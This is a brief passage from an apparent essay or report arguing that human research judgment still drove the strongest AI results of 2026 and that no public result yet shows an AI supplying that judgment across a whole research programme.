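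People still supplied that kind of judgment in the strongest results of 2026 and in Anthropic's own research. A superhuman AI researcher would have to supply it throughout a research programme, and no public result yet shows an AI doing that.
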